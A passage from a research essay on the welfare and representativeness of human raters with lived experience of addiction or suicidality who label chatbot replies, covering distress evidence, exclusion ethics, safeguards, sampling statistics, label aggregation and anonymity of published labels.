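*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. The high response rate reduces the worry that only the most troubled people answered. About 24% reported moderate to severe distress. Moderators who saw material they found distressing every day scored about 4.5 points worse on a 40-point scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less than monthly did hardly any better than the weekly or monthly group. But people who are already struggling may find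 more of the same material distressing, so their distress could be leading them to report daily exposure.

Moderators also see many videos and photographs, including some of child abuse. Text may leave fewer images in the mind. In the best-known case of text labelling for AI, employees of the outsourcing company Sama in Nairobi labelled passages about sexual abuse, violence, suicide and self-harm. OpenAI used the labelled passages to build a filter. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that the workers earned less than $2 an hour. The four workers it interviewed all said that the job had scarred them, and that sessions with counsellors were rare and didn't help.

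Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes people who had worked on ChatGPT joining Facebook and TikTok moderators to demand that the companies answer for the harm. Lawsuits over moderation have followed. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 people are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings. More than 100 former workers are seeking redress over their conditions, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*. The dispute continued in November 2026, as Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

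These cases are good evidence that labelling work can seriously harm some people. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody has surveyed the colleagues who didn't complain. The workers also object to low pay, intimidation and dismissals, any of which could make a person ill even if they never read anything disturbing. Paying raters well and treating them decently would remove some of the risk, but it isn't clear how much.

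### Crisis-line volunteers

Crisis line volunteers deal with the same subjects as the raters, often in text chats, and many have been through something similar themselves. *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors* (Willems, Drossaert and colleagues, 2020) reviews 13 studies of these volunteers, published between 1973 and 2018. None of the studies followed volunteers over time, and only four of the eight surveys among them used validated measures.

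The rates range from 3% to 77%, but they measure very different things. The lowest is for minimal suicidal thoughts, and the highest is for symptoms of compassion fatigue, the exhaustion that comes from caring for people who are suffering. In one study, 22% of the volunteers met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder, and in another, 28% had moderate to very high distress. Burnout rates also varied widely with the question asked. In one survey, 54% of volunteers had felt burned out at some time on the line, while in another only 6% scored moderate or high on emotional exhaustion.

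Not knowing what became of callers, or whether the help had worked, contributed to burnout among volunteers. Raters know even less, because a volunteer at least hears the caller's next sentence, while a rater may never learn whether anyone answered the message.

Helpline volunteers with more trauma in their own past were more distressed after a stressful call. Spence and DeMarco cite a review of legal professionals that found the same link between personal trauma and secondary trauma (trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering). Volunteers with more years on the line reported less stress, though this may be because those who coped badly had left. Volunteers also felt less stress when more colleagues were on shift with them, whereas many raters work alone at home.

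### Peer workers in mental health and addiction services

Peer workers are the group most similar to the people a developer would recruit. *The impact of working as a peer worker in mental health services* (Gillard, Foster and colleagues, 2022) followed 32 of them in England for a year. They had all had mental health problems, and they supported people leaving psychiatric hospital. They worked about 18 hours a week on average, supervised by an experienced peer worker.

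After four months their wellbeing had fallen by nearly four points on a scale from 14 to 70, but after a year it was back to about where it started. Their emotional exhaustion averaged 11.8 at the end, far below the 19.7 typical of British nurses. None reported a psychiatric admission or a visit to emergency care for their mental health in the three months before either the first or the last interview. They became somewhat more detached from the people they supported, and this lasted.

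The year-end figures cover only 21 of the 32, and the missing people may have been doing worse. Still, Gillard and colleagues cite a larger study, of 152 peer workers in services for US veterans, that found a similar pattern. Burnout rose over their first six months but not over the whole year, and was about as common as among other mental health staff. A survey of 67 peer workers in Australia, *Workplace experiences of mental health consumer peer workers in New South Wales*, also found no significant difference from other mental health workers in burnout or plans to leave.

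Other figures are less reassuring. In a survey of 84 peer workers in one US state, 44% had a mental health relapse while in the job. The survey didn't compare them with similar people in other work, and depression and psychosis often return anyway, so the job may not have caused the relapses. In the National Health Service, 862 peer workers had substantially more absence and turnover than the workforce as a whole, though poor contracts could explain some of that.

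*Workforce outcomes among substance use peer supports* (Bell, Watson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 US studies of peer workers in addiction support. In the surveys that measured exhaustion, between one-third and two-thirds of peer workers reported levels that suggest burnout, though many were still very satisfied with the job. The most common design was a single survey, and Bell and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time. Four of the 20 studies discuss peer workers who went back to uncontrolled drug use or drinking, but the review gives no rate, so a developer can't use it to estimate how likely a rater in recovery is to relapse.

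Interviews with peer supporters show how sharing a history with the people they help can hurt them. *Peer supporters' mental health and emotional wellbeing needs* describes people whose own trauma came back as they listened to others, and who were upset when someone they supported relapsed. *Running myself ragged*, a study of peer workers who respond to overdoses, found that the workers identified closely with the people they helped, who were often their friends. One worker had lost a couple of their best friends in the previous two years or so.

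There is good evidence of benefit too, though most of it comes from interviews. In Gillard and colleagues' study, peer workers felt valued, gained confidence and found a use for experiences they had considered wasted. Six studies in Bell and colleagues' review describe the job as strengthening workers' own recovery through a sense of purpose, support from others and seeing clients get better.

Labelling removes many of the rewards of peer work along with many of its strains. Raters won't lose a friend they have been supporting or take a call at midnight, but they also won't see anyone recover or be thanked for their help. A developer could give back a little by showing raters how their labels changed the chatbot's replies, though seeing improved scores is much less rewarding than watching someone reach a year sober. Research on peer work is therefore not enough to conclude that labelling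 helps raters' recovery.

### When researchers ask about trauma and suicide

The best evidence that distressing subjects do little harm comes from people who answered questions about their own lives. *Does it hurt to ask?* (Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues, 2015) pooled results from 73,959 people who had taken part in trauma research. Some were upset at the time, though not extremely, and participants generally found taking part worthwhile and didn't regret it. People with a history of trauma or PTSD were more upset than others, especially in interviews, but they didn't regret taking part either.

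*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found that participants' suicidal thoughts fell slightly, by 0.13 standard deviations, after they answered questions about suicide or saw material about it. Some of that fall may be recovery that would have happened anyway. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 studies and found no significant harm.

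*Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites a meta-analysis in which about a quarter of participants in trauma research reported some distress, and a large study in which 94% rated the risk of taking part as more than minimal.

How people engage with the subject also affects how distressing they find it. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* describes a study of 100 women with PTSD who were assessed for three to four hours a day over three days. Only 8% found the questionnaires distressing, but 53% found talking about the trauma distressing. Even so, 95% would have done it again, though they were seeking therapy, which gave them a reason to put up with it.

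This research is a poor guide to weeks of labelling. Participants talk about their own lives to an interested listener, and many find that a relief, whereas raters read about strangers' lives and nobody asks about theirs. Participants can also leave without losing wages. In a University of Nebraska–Lincoln article on the meta-analysis, one of the researchers gives this control as a reason the questions do so little harm.

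Quantity matters as well. Suppose that one conversation in 500 comes painfully close to a particular rater's own history. The chance of meeting at least one among $n$ conversations is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{499}{500}\right)^n$$

Suppose a rare event happens in one of every 500 conversations, a figure invented for illustration. In a research session with ten conversations, the chance of it happening at least once is 2%. For a rater who reads 60 conversations a day, four days a week, for six weeks, the total is 1,440 and the chance is 94%. Any rare event becomes likely with enough reading.

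*Understanding suicidal transitions in Australian adults*, a plan for a long-term study, concludes from earlier work that even repeated and intensive questions about suicide don't increase distress in people at high risk. That counts against the idea that every encounter with the subject does a little more damage. But those people were answering questions about themselves, not reading a stranger's account of an overdose as one of 60 conversations.

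### Whether to exclude people for their own protection

Many people who study suicide object to rules that exclude people from research for fear of harming them. A developer that refused to hire anyone with a history of crisis would be applying a similar rule. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* reports a 2015 survey in which 65% of ethics committee members feared that such research could increase participants' suicide risk, and calls this fear a myth. *The ethics of doing nothing. Suicide-bereavement and research* points out that overestimating the risk also harms people, because it delays research that could help bereaved families. Blades and colleagues want committees to consider what people lose by being excluded.

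Someone turned away from labelling work because they were once suicidal loses the pay and a say in how chatbots treat people like them, based on a guess about what they can cope with. The developer then trains its system on the judgements of people who have never needed it. Applicants also learn to hide their past, which leaves the most vulnerable raters without support.

Research on crisis lines, lawyers and study participants all suggests that people with a history of trauma are more at risk on average. That is a reason for care, but not enough to justify banning them from this work. Willems and colleagues found that younger crisis line volunteers were more exhausted and distressed than older ones, but hardly anyone would bar young adults from volunteering.

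The reply is that labelling is a job, unlike taking part in research. Ethics committees oversee researchers, and participants usually give up only an hour or two. A rater who needs money for rent may accept work they would refuse if they had savings, and may keep going when they should stop. The worst outcomes, a relapse or a suicide attempt, can't be undone. A company also has less right than a suicide prevention study to ask people to suffer for the common good, particularly if other people could provide labels nearly as good.

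That reply is strongest for people who are in crisis now. Vowels and colleagues excluded such people from their survey, and a developer has more reason to do so because it would be asking for weeks of work. I think the case for excluding people whose crisis is over is weak, as long as they can stop without losing money. A sensible compromise is a short paid trial with real examples of the material, after which applicants decide whether to continue. Someone who is unwell when they apply could keep their place and start later.

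Even this compromise has a drawback, because it excludes people in the hot state, who most resemble the recipient at the time of the conversation. A developer could still ask a few of them for one judgement about one reply, which is much closer to the research that has proved safe.

### Which safeguards work

Almost nobody has tested whether safeguards for raters work. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends daily limits, opt-outs, mental health resources and dividing difficult items among a team, but offers no evidence that any of these works.

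Content warnings are the best-studied safeguard, and they perform poorly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet) pooled the experiments on them. According to a summary by Life in Mind, an Australian suicide prevention project, warnings made no meaningful difference to how people felt about the material or whether they avoided it, and they made people more anxious beforehand. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the researchers suggested a warning can make the material more tempting. Labelling each item "this conversation mentions overdose" would therefore probably not help raters, and might make them slightly more anxious before they open it.

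Opting out of a whole subject lets raters decide once, in advance, instead of having to turn away at the last moment, which people tend not to do. No study seems to have tested this. The software that sorts conversations by subject will make mistakes, so a rater who has opted out of overdoses will still occasionally see a conversation about one. Raters also need to be able to change their choices privately, since a list of the subjects someone avoids can reveal what they have been through.

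The evidence for limiting hours is mixed. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and daily hours of distressing material. But most of their moderators spent about four hours a day or fewer on it, probably because employers already capped exposure, so the study offers little evidence about eight-hour exposure. Willems and colleagues cite a study in which volunteers were more stressed after shifts with more total time on calls. Spence and DeMarco's results suggest that days off from the material may matter more than shorter days, because only daily exposure was associated with greater distress. A developer could act on that cheaply by giving raters crisis conversations two days a week and ordinary ones on the others, and could easily test it by randomly assigning raters to this schedule or a daily one.

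Supervision has the most consistent evidence, although all of it is observational. Crisis-line volunteers with good supervision had less burnout. Ten of the studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed linked supportive supervisors to better outcomes for peer workers, and three linked a lack of support to burnout. The evidence is less clear on whether supervisors need lived experience. Peer workers in one study wanted more supervisors who had it, but another study found no significant link between supervisors' lived experience and peer workers' job satisfaction.

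Counselling helps raters much less if they don't trust the service. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress did not differ significantly from that of moderators who didn't. Those who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed, whether or not they used the services. Distressed people may simply be more suspicious. Still, a rater hired for being in recovery and sober has an obvious reason to keep quiet if the counsellor reports to the company, so an outside counsellor would be safer.

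Talking to friends about the work may also help. In Gauthier and colleagues' international survey, moderators who had told more people about their work had milder symptoms of PTSD and depression. Developers often make raters sign confidentiality agreements, and a badly worded one could stop a rater from telling a partner or sponsor why they had a terrible day. The agreement should protect the people in the conversations and leave raters free to talk about themselves.

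Nobody seems to have tested paid leave for raters. Peer workers in Bell and colleagues' review valued supervisors who encouraged them to take time off, and two studies found that they worried less about relapse when their employer had a plan for it. Without one, they feared for their jobs, and some described shame and rejection even from fellow peer workers. A developer should decide before hiring what happens if a rater drinks again. If "in recovery" is a condition of the job, a relapse costs the rater their income in the week they can least afford it, so they will probably hide it and carry on labelling. Paid leave and a guaranteed place afterwards would give them a reason to say so. (It would also be odd to dismiss someone from a job rating replies to relapse because they now know more about it.)

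Synthetic (invented) conversations remove one source of distress, because no real person was in danger. The developer can also leave out details that add nothing to the rating, such as a method of suicide. But Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their invented posts still exposed raters to hateful ideas, and a convincing story about an overdose may upset a survivor even if they know that a model wrote it. Red-teamers provoke AI systems into producing harmful material so that developers can fix the problem, and much of what disturbs them is also invented. *When Testing AI Tests Us* raises the same concern about their distress.

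Invented conversations can also be worse data. Simulated clients tend to be more articulate and cooperative than people in distress, and raters who know that nobody is waiting for help may judge replies less carefully. Developers could reasonably use invented conversations to train raters and to cover the most dangerous subjects, and use real messages, with consent, for the rest. When the messages are real, developers could at least tell raters whether anyone followed up with the person who wrote them, since not knowing is part of what wears down crisis-line volunteers.

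### What skipping does to the labels

Letting raters avoid certain subjects protects them, but it changes whose judgement the system learns from. People who have survived an overdose are probably the most likely to opt out of conversations about overdoses, which are the ones the developer hired them to label.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 raters, half of whom have survived an overdose. For one message, 80% of the survivors and 40% of the others prefer a reply that asks a question to one that offers a plan, so the question wins with 60% overall. If 40 of the 50 survivors skip the subject, 60 raters remain. Of these, 8 survivors and 20 others choose the question, which is 47%, so the plan wins even though no rater has changed their mind or made a mistake.

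The developer can correct for this by counting each of the ten remaining survivors five times, which brings the result back to 60%. This works only if the survivors who stayed judge as those who left would have. They may not. People who can read about overdoses calmly could have had milder experiences or recovered more fully, and may be less sympathetic to someone who hasn't recovered. The correction also makes half of the result depend on ten people.

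A developer needs to count how many raters with each kind of experience skip a subject, without recording their names. If nearly all the survivors avoid it, the developer could recruit others who are willing, or ask those who opted out to comment on the written rules, which doesn't require reading anyone's messages. Pressing them to stay would also make the labels less reliable. Distress is associated with less accurate reading of other people's feelings, and a rater who is rushing through a conversation may click on whichever reply is shorter.

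## How many raters are needed, and whom they speak for

Once an overdose survivor has labeled many conversations, a developer learns very little from that person's further labels about how survivors in general would judge a reply. If most survivors opt out of conversations about overdoses, the easiest fix is to ask the few who remain to label more of them, but this doesn't increase the number of people sampled.

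### More labels from the same people

Suppose that $k$ raters each label $n$ conversations, and the developer averages the labels to estimate how often survivors would call a reply harmful. Some raters call things harmful more readily than others, and $T$ is the standard deviation of those differences. Each rater's labels also vary because of slips, moods and the particular conversations they were given, and $S$ is the standard deviation of that noise. If the developer repeated the exercise with new people, the panel's average would vary with a variance of

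$$\frac{T^2}{k} + \frac{S^2}{kn}$$

Giving each rater more conversations shrinks only the second term. The first term shrinks only if the developer hires more people.

The two Chicago experts marked aggression on 13.4% and 20.3% of the same 1,851 tweets. The standard deviation of their rates is $6.9/\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.9 points, and the standard error of their average is about 3.5 points. Almost all of that error comes from $T$, since chance alone would shift one person's rate over 1,851 tweets by only about 0.9 points. If both experts had labelled ten times as many tweets, the standard error would have fallen from 3.45 points to 3.40. Adding two more experts who varied as much would have cut it to 2.4.

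The margin of a 95% interval for the wider community's average is the standard error times a multiplier that depends on how many people were measured. With only two people, it is very hard to estimate how much people differ, so the multiplier is 12.7 and the interval is about ±44 points. With twenty experts who varied as much, the standard error would be 1.1 points, the multiplier 2.1 and the interval about ±2.3. The interval for two experts extends well below zero, which is impossible for a percentage and a sign that two people are too few for this kind of estimate.

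Researchers who count every label as separate evidence overstate their certainty. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this using 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They simulated a comparison between two AI models, making one worse by scrambling 30% of its responses. With 5,000 labels, the difference in accuracy had a p-value of .019 when they ignored who had given each label, and .045 when they took it into account. In a second dataset, where the same raters labelled social media comments in batches of 20, taking the rater into account raised the number of labels needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures.

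Studies agree less on how to divide a fixed number of labels between more items and more raters per item. For the chatbot conversations, Pandita and colleagues generally got the best results with 40 to 100 raters per conversation, though for the social media comments one rater each was often enough. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also favours fewer items with up to 100 responses each. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of machine translation, found that rating many documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. That study had only three ratings per document, so it couldn't test large panels, and people probably disagree less about mistranslations than about what is comforting.

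The number of ratings per conversation is also different from the number of raters. A developer could hire 200 people in recovery but have only three of them read each conversation. That would give a good estimate of how people in recovery judge replies overall, but three ratings would be a poor guide to whether they disagree about a particular reply.

A small pilot can help to set the number. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively AI models draw, first estimates the correlation $\rho$ between two people's scores for the same drawing. The number of raters whose average would reach a reliability of 0.75 is then

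$$k = \left\lceil \frac{3(1-\rho)}{\rho} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Applied to the three psychiatrists who rated 360 AI replies, the rule gives 12 psychiatrists for empathy and about 30 for boundaries.

However, Jafari and colleagues argue that a larger pool would not resolve the psychiatrists' disagreements. It wouldn't make them agree, but it would at least show how common each view of good care is, which three people can't.

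### The people recruiters miss

The ±2.3 points is valid only if the twenty experts are a random sample, with everyone in the community equally likely to be chosen. Hardly anyone recruits raters this way. A violence prevention organisation picked the Chicago experts, one of whom worked for it. The formula accounts only for chance differences in who is picked, not for bias that the recruitment method introduces across the whole panel.

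In *The UK National Recovery Survey* (Day, Manitsa and colleagues, 2024), 102 of 2,061 people, or 5%, said they had overcome an alcohol or drug problem, which suggests well over two million adults nationwide. Most of them may never have gone to a clinic or a recovery group. According to *Epidemiology of Recovery From Alcohol Use Disorder*, most surveys find that fewer than a quarter of people who need help with drinking use services or groups, and more than 70% of recoveries happen outside treatment.

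Suppose that 30% of people who have overcome a drinking problem had help and 70% did not. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second prefer the question to the plan, the question has 49% support overall. A developer who recruits 2,000 raters through recovery groups would find about 70% support, with an interval of only ±2 points. In this invented example, the narrow interval would make a wrong estimate of overall support look reliable.

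People who avoid services may also be the most likely to write to a chatbot, which would be a reason to include raters who recovered alone. Those raters probably had milder problems on average, so a developer might give their views less weight on conversations about a crisis.

Some people stay away because treatment harmed them. Someone once detained in hospital by doctors might strongly object to a reply urging them to call an ambulance, but is unlikely to answer an advert passed on by that hospital. Partnership on AI's *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement* warns that members of marginalised communities are often wary of projects led by companies. Recruiting through one institution makes this worse. *Missed Opportunities for Human-Centered AI Research* (Yoo, Woo and colleagues, 2024) examines a project that used online activity to predict mental illness. The project's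 participants were all patients of one hospital, aged 15 to 35, and had few opportunities to influence the research.

Eligibility rules that protect people in crisis also exclude their views. *Experiences of Suicidality Following Discharge From a Mental Health Inpatient Unit* (Heapy, Haddock and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which the suicide rate in the three months after leaving a psychiatric ward was about 100 times that of the general population. A developer that requires raters to have been well for six months excludes everyone in those three months, and so has to guess what the people at greatest risk would want.

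A panel of raters cannot include people who died by suicide or overdose. *Factors prompting and deterring suicides on the roads* draws all its evidence from people who had considered suicide or survived an attempt, and acknowledges that fatal attempts may differ in important ways. Fatal overdoses may also differ from those people survive. Survivors can describe what helped them, but they can say less about the replies that failed. Bereaved relatives can fill in a little of this, although only as observers.

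Readers can also easily mistake relatives for survivors in descriptions of a panel. Purdon, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *Lived Experience Participation in Suicide Prevention Activities in Australia, a Scoping Review*, looked at 42 studies and found that many did not define lived experience. One national body in Australia counts anyone "touched by suicide in any way" as having lived experience, so a panel that met its definition might include nobody who had ever been suicidal.

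Other people have the right experience but can't safely disclose it, such as a nurse who once stole medication or a parent in a custody dispute. Researchers sometimes use substitutes for people who are hard to include. In one study covered by *Opportunities and challenges in involving people with lived experience of inclusion health*, a review about end-of-life research, 18 professionals stood in for prisoners because of worries about the prisoners' wellbeing. The review itself could draw on the reflections of only five people with lived experience.

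A developer can calculate and report how much these gaps could matter. Suppose 40% of the people it wants to hear from are out of reach, and 70% of the rest prefer the question. If everyone out of reach preferred the plan, overall support for the question would be 42%. If they all preferred the question, it would be 82%. The developer can't tell which reply most people want without some assumption about the missing people.

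### What a small panel can do

Health researchers have argued for years about what makes a patient panel representative, because funders in Britain expect them to involve patients and most do so through small panels. *Whose voices?* (O'Shea, Chambers and Boaz, 2016), a study of meetings at a National Health Service body, found that some people thought being representative meant describing one patient's experience, while others thought it meant reaching large numbers of people. *A patient and public involvement (PPI) toolkit for meaningful and flexible involvement* avoids the word "representative" and uses "public contributor" instead.

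A common complaint is that researchers keep inviting the same few people. Okoroji, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and mental health research*, call one version of this "elite capture". *How, why, for whom, and in what contexts organisational and team dynamics* explains the term as choosing a small and relatively privileged group who can conform to academic norms. AI projects have the same problem. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 projects that had involved the public and interviewed five AI researchers. Most of the projects recruited through organisations, and all five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. One said that staying close to home means "talking to the same people with the same interests".

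Labelling work would favour people who read quickly, own a computer and have a quiet room. If the developer also screens applicants by how closely they match its reference answers, it will select people who already judge replies the way its staff do.

Developers can also raise doubts about representativeness selectively. Knowles, Walkington and colleagues (2022) compared two patient panels in Greater Manchester in *Contributors are representative, as long as they agree*. When a panel of people with lived experience asked for changes to a project, two researchers questioned whether such a small group was representative, and the team rejected the changes. When a panel of experienced volunteers approved of other projects, the researchers reported that it had given "a patient perspective". Members of that panel knew that researchers called them "the usual suspects".

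The evidence is limited, because these were different panels advising different teams, and the rejected changes may have been bad ideas. But an AI company could face the same temptation. It could dismiss three raters in recovery as outliers if they dislike its chatbot, and advertise their approval if they like it. It could prevent this by deciding how it will use the labels before it sees them.

The usual reply to these criticisms is that a few voices are better than none. Kim and colleagues interviewed a researcher who regretted leaving out a group of people and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* gives a good example of what a few people can notice. Members of the public who reviewed police records identified sexual assaults that might otherwise have been classed as improper searches.

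This argument is convincing when the task is to find problems. Suppose that 30% of people in recovery would notice that a reply sounds like a brush-off. The chance that at least one of five randomly chosen raters notices is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, and one person is enough to raise the problem. But five raters are too few to show whether 10% or 60% of people in recovery would object. A small panel is therefore well suited to criticising the rating rules and suggesting replies nobody had considered, but much less suited to supplying the scores for a reward model.

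### Ways of combining the labels

Even a well-chosen panel can lose its influence when the developer combines its labels. Suppose nine raters judge the two replies to the person who relapsed. All three raters in recovery and one of the other six choose the question, while the remaining five choose the plan.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The plan wins by 5 votes to 4 |
| Share of all votes | 44% for the question |
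| Separate scores | 100% for the question among raters in recovery, 17% among the others |
| Equal weight for each group | 58% for the question |

Under majority vote, the developer would have got the same label without hiring anyone in recovery. If the pattern repeats across thousands of conversations, majority vote selects the plan every time, and the final dataset has no record that anyone disagreed.

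In real datasets, majority votes can represent some raters poorly. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared majority votes with individual raters' labels on eight tasks. For disgust, 27 of 82 raters had low agreement with the majority (a kappa below 0.3). More than 450 of 1,481 raters had similarly low agreement when judging whether a text was positive or negative. On that task, Black raters agreed with the majority slightly less than white raters did (0.37 against 0.42), but the researchers found no significant difference by gender or politics. Some of the low agreement may come from careless raters. Majority votes represented people more evenly on joy and, to some extent, on sadness, which is somewhat reassuring for labeling emotional conversations.

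Training on all the votes instead of only the winning choice preserves some of the minority's influence, but it can exaggerate a small lead. With the invented settings from the first reward model example, a 5–4 vote for the plan would lead the chatbot to offer it about 75% of the time.

As with the overdose survivors, the drawback of weighting is that the result rests on fewer people. If the two groups count equally, each rater in recovery counts twice as much as each of the others, and the nine raters give about as much statistical precision as eight equally weighted ones. If the developer instead gives the three raters in recovery 90% of the weight, because nearly all the chatbot's users have an addiction, the nine give less precision than four would. Somebody also has to choose the weights, and Jafari and colleagues describe combining labels as a policy choice because it determines which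 mistakes a system makes and who bears the risk. They suggest that a tool built for one setting, such as a crisis line, could give more weight to raters whose approach suits it. A general chatbot, however, often can't identify which kind of user it is answering.

Separate scores postpone that choice and keep the disagreement visible. They work best if people within each group mostly agree, which they may not. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI systems respond to indirect mentions of self-harm. Three peer-support practitioners and three clinicians in Singapore each labeled the same 30 cases. The labels from pairs of peer-support practitioners overlapped by only about half on average. The researchers then built an automated profile of each person, which recommended what a good reply to each of 10,003 messages should do.

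The researchers tested five AI systems on 2,001 of the messages. GPT 5.6 Terra's replies fully met the recommendations 64.8% of the time according to one peer-support practitioner's profile and 90.5% according to another's. Across the three clinicians' profiles, the figure ranged from 37.0% to 77.7%. Some profiles contain more recommendations than others, which explains part of these differences. When the researchers counted the share of recommendations each reply met, the gap between the two peer-support profiles fell from 25.7 points to 10.7, but a single "peer support score" would still have hidden it.

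The profiles produced thousands of labels, but there were still only three people in each group. They also agreed with one another slightly more than the people did, so automation may have removed some of the disagreement that the researchers wanted to keep. (The paper doesn't report whether the peer-support practitioners had lived experience.)

Disagreement among raters can be useful. Jafari and colleagues recommend that when raters are sharply divided, the system should behave more cautiously or a person should review the conversation. In the relapse case, if raters split between the plan and the question, the developer might use a third reply that checks that the person is safe and asks whether they want ideas or just company.

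### What to publish

Developers can publish the winning label only, the share of votes for each option, each rater's labels under a code, or those labels together with the rater's background. Prabhakaran and colleagues urge developers to publish individual labels, preferably anonymously, and to include raters' backgrounds where they can do so responsibly. Other researchers could then combine the labels by a different method, or check whether raters in recovery judge replies differently from other raters.

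*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes the privacy risk of publishing individual labels as low in most cases, partly because the people labelling medical data are "usually professionals" and not vulnerable. That reasoning doesn't apply to raters a developer hired because they had survived an overdose.

Removing names may not be enough to keep raters anonymous. Suppose a dataset lists the choices of 20 raters under codes, and a colleague has heard one of them mention how they voted on five conversations. If votes were as unpredictable as coin flips, each of the other 19 raters would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five, so the colleague could probably identify the rater's code and read everything else recorded under it. Real votes are more alike, so the colleague would need to know more of them, but a rater labels hundreds of conversations. Labels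 can also give clues to a rater's demographics. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) found that when a model grouped raters by how they labelled, the groups differed in their typical demographic features.

Separate scores for small groups have a similar problem. "Three of three raters in recovery chose the question" reveals how each of them voted. Larger groups help, and *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) mentions increasing the number of raters as one way to reduce the privacy risk. After publication, a rater can still withdraw consent, but the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

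Tan and colleagues withheld their raters' identities, original labels and written comments, and plan to release only the automated profiles' output. This protects the six people, but outsiders can't check how faithfully the profiles reproduce their judgements. For some purposes, *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) offers an alternative that predicts ratings from demographic details and survey answers about people's online preferences, without using an ID to link each person to their ratings. The survey answers were useful and less intrusive than extensive demographic questions, but a developer that needs to know whether someone has relapsed still has to ask.

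Giving each rater a new code for every batch of conversations would make raters harder to trace, but it would also stop outsiders from calculating $T$, because they could no longer tell which labels came from the same person. The developer can solve this by keeping individual labels private, calculating $T$ and $S$ itself, and publishing both along with the vote shares for any group large enough to hide its members. For closer checks, it could let outside researchers analyse the individual labels on its own computers without taking copies away.
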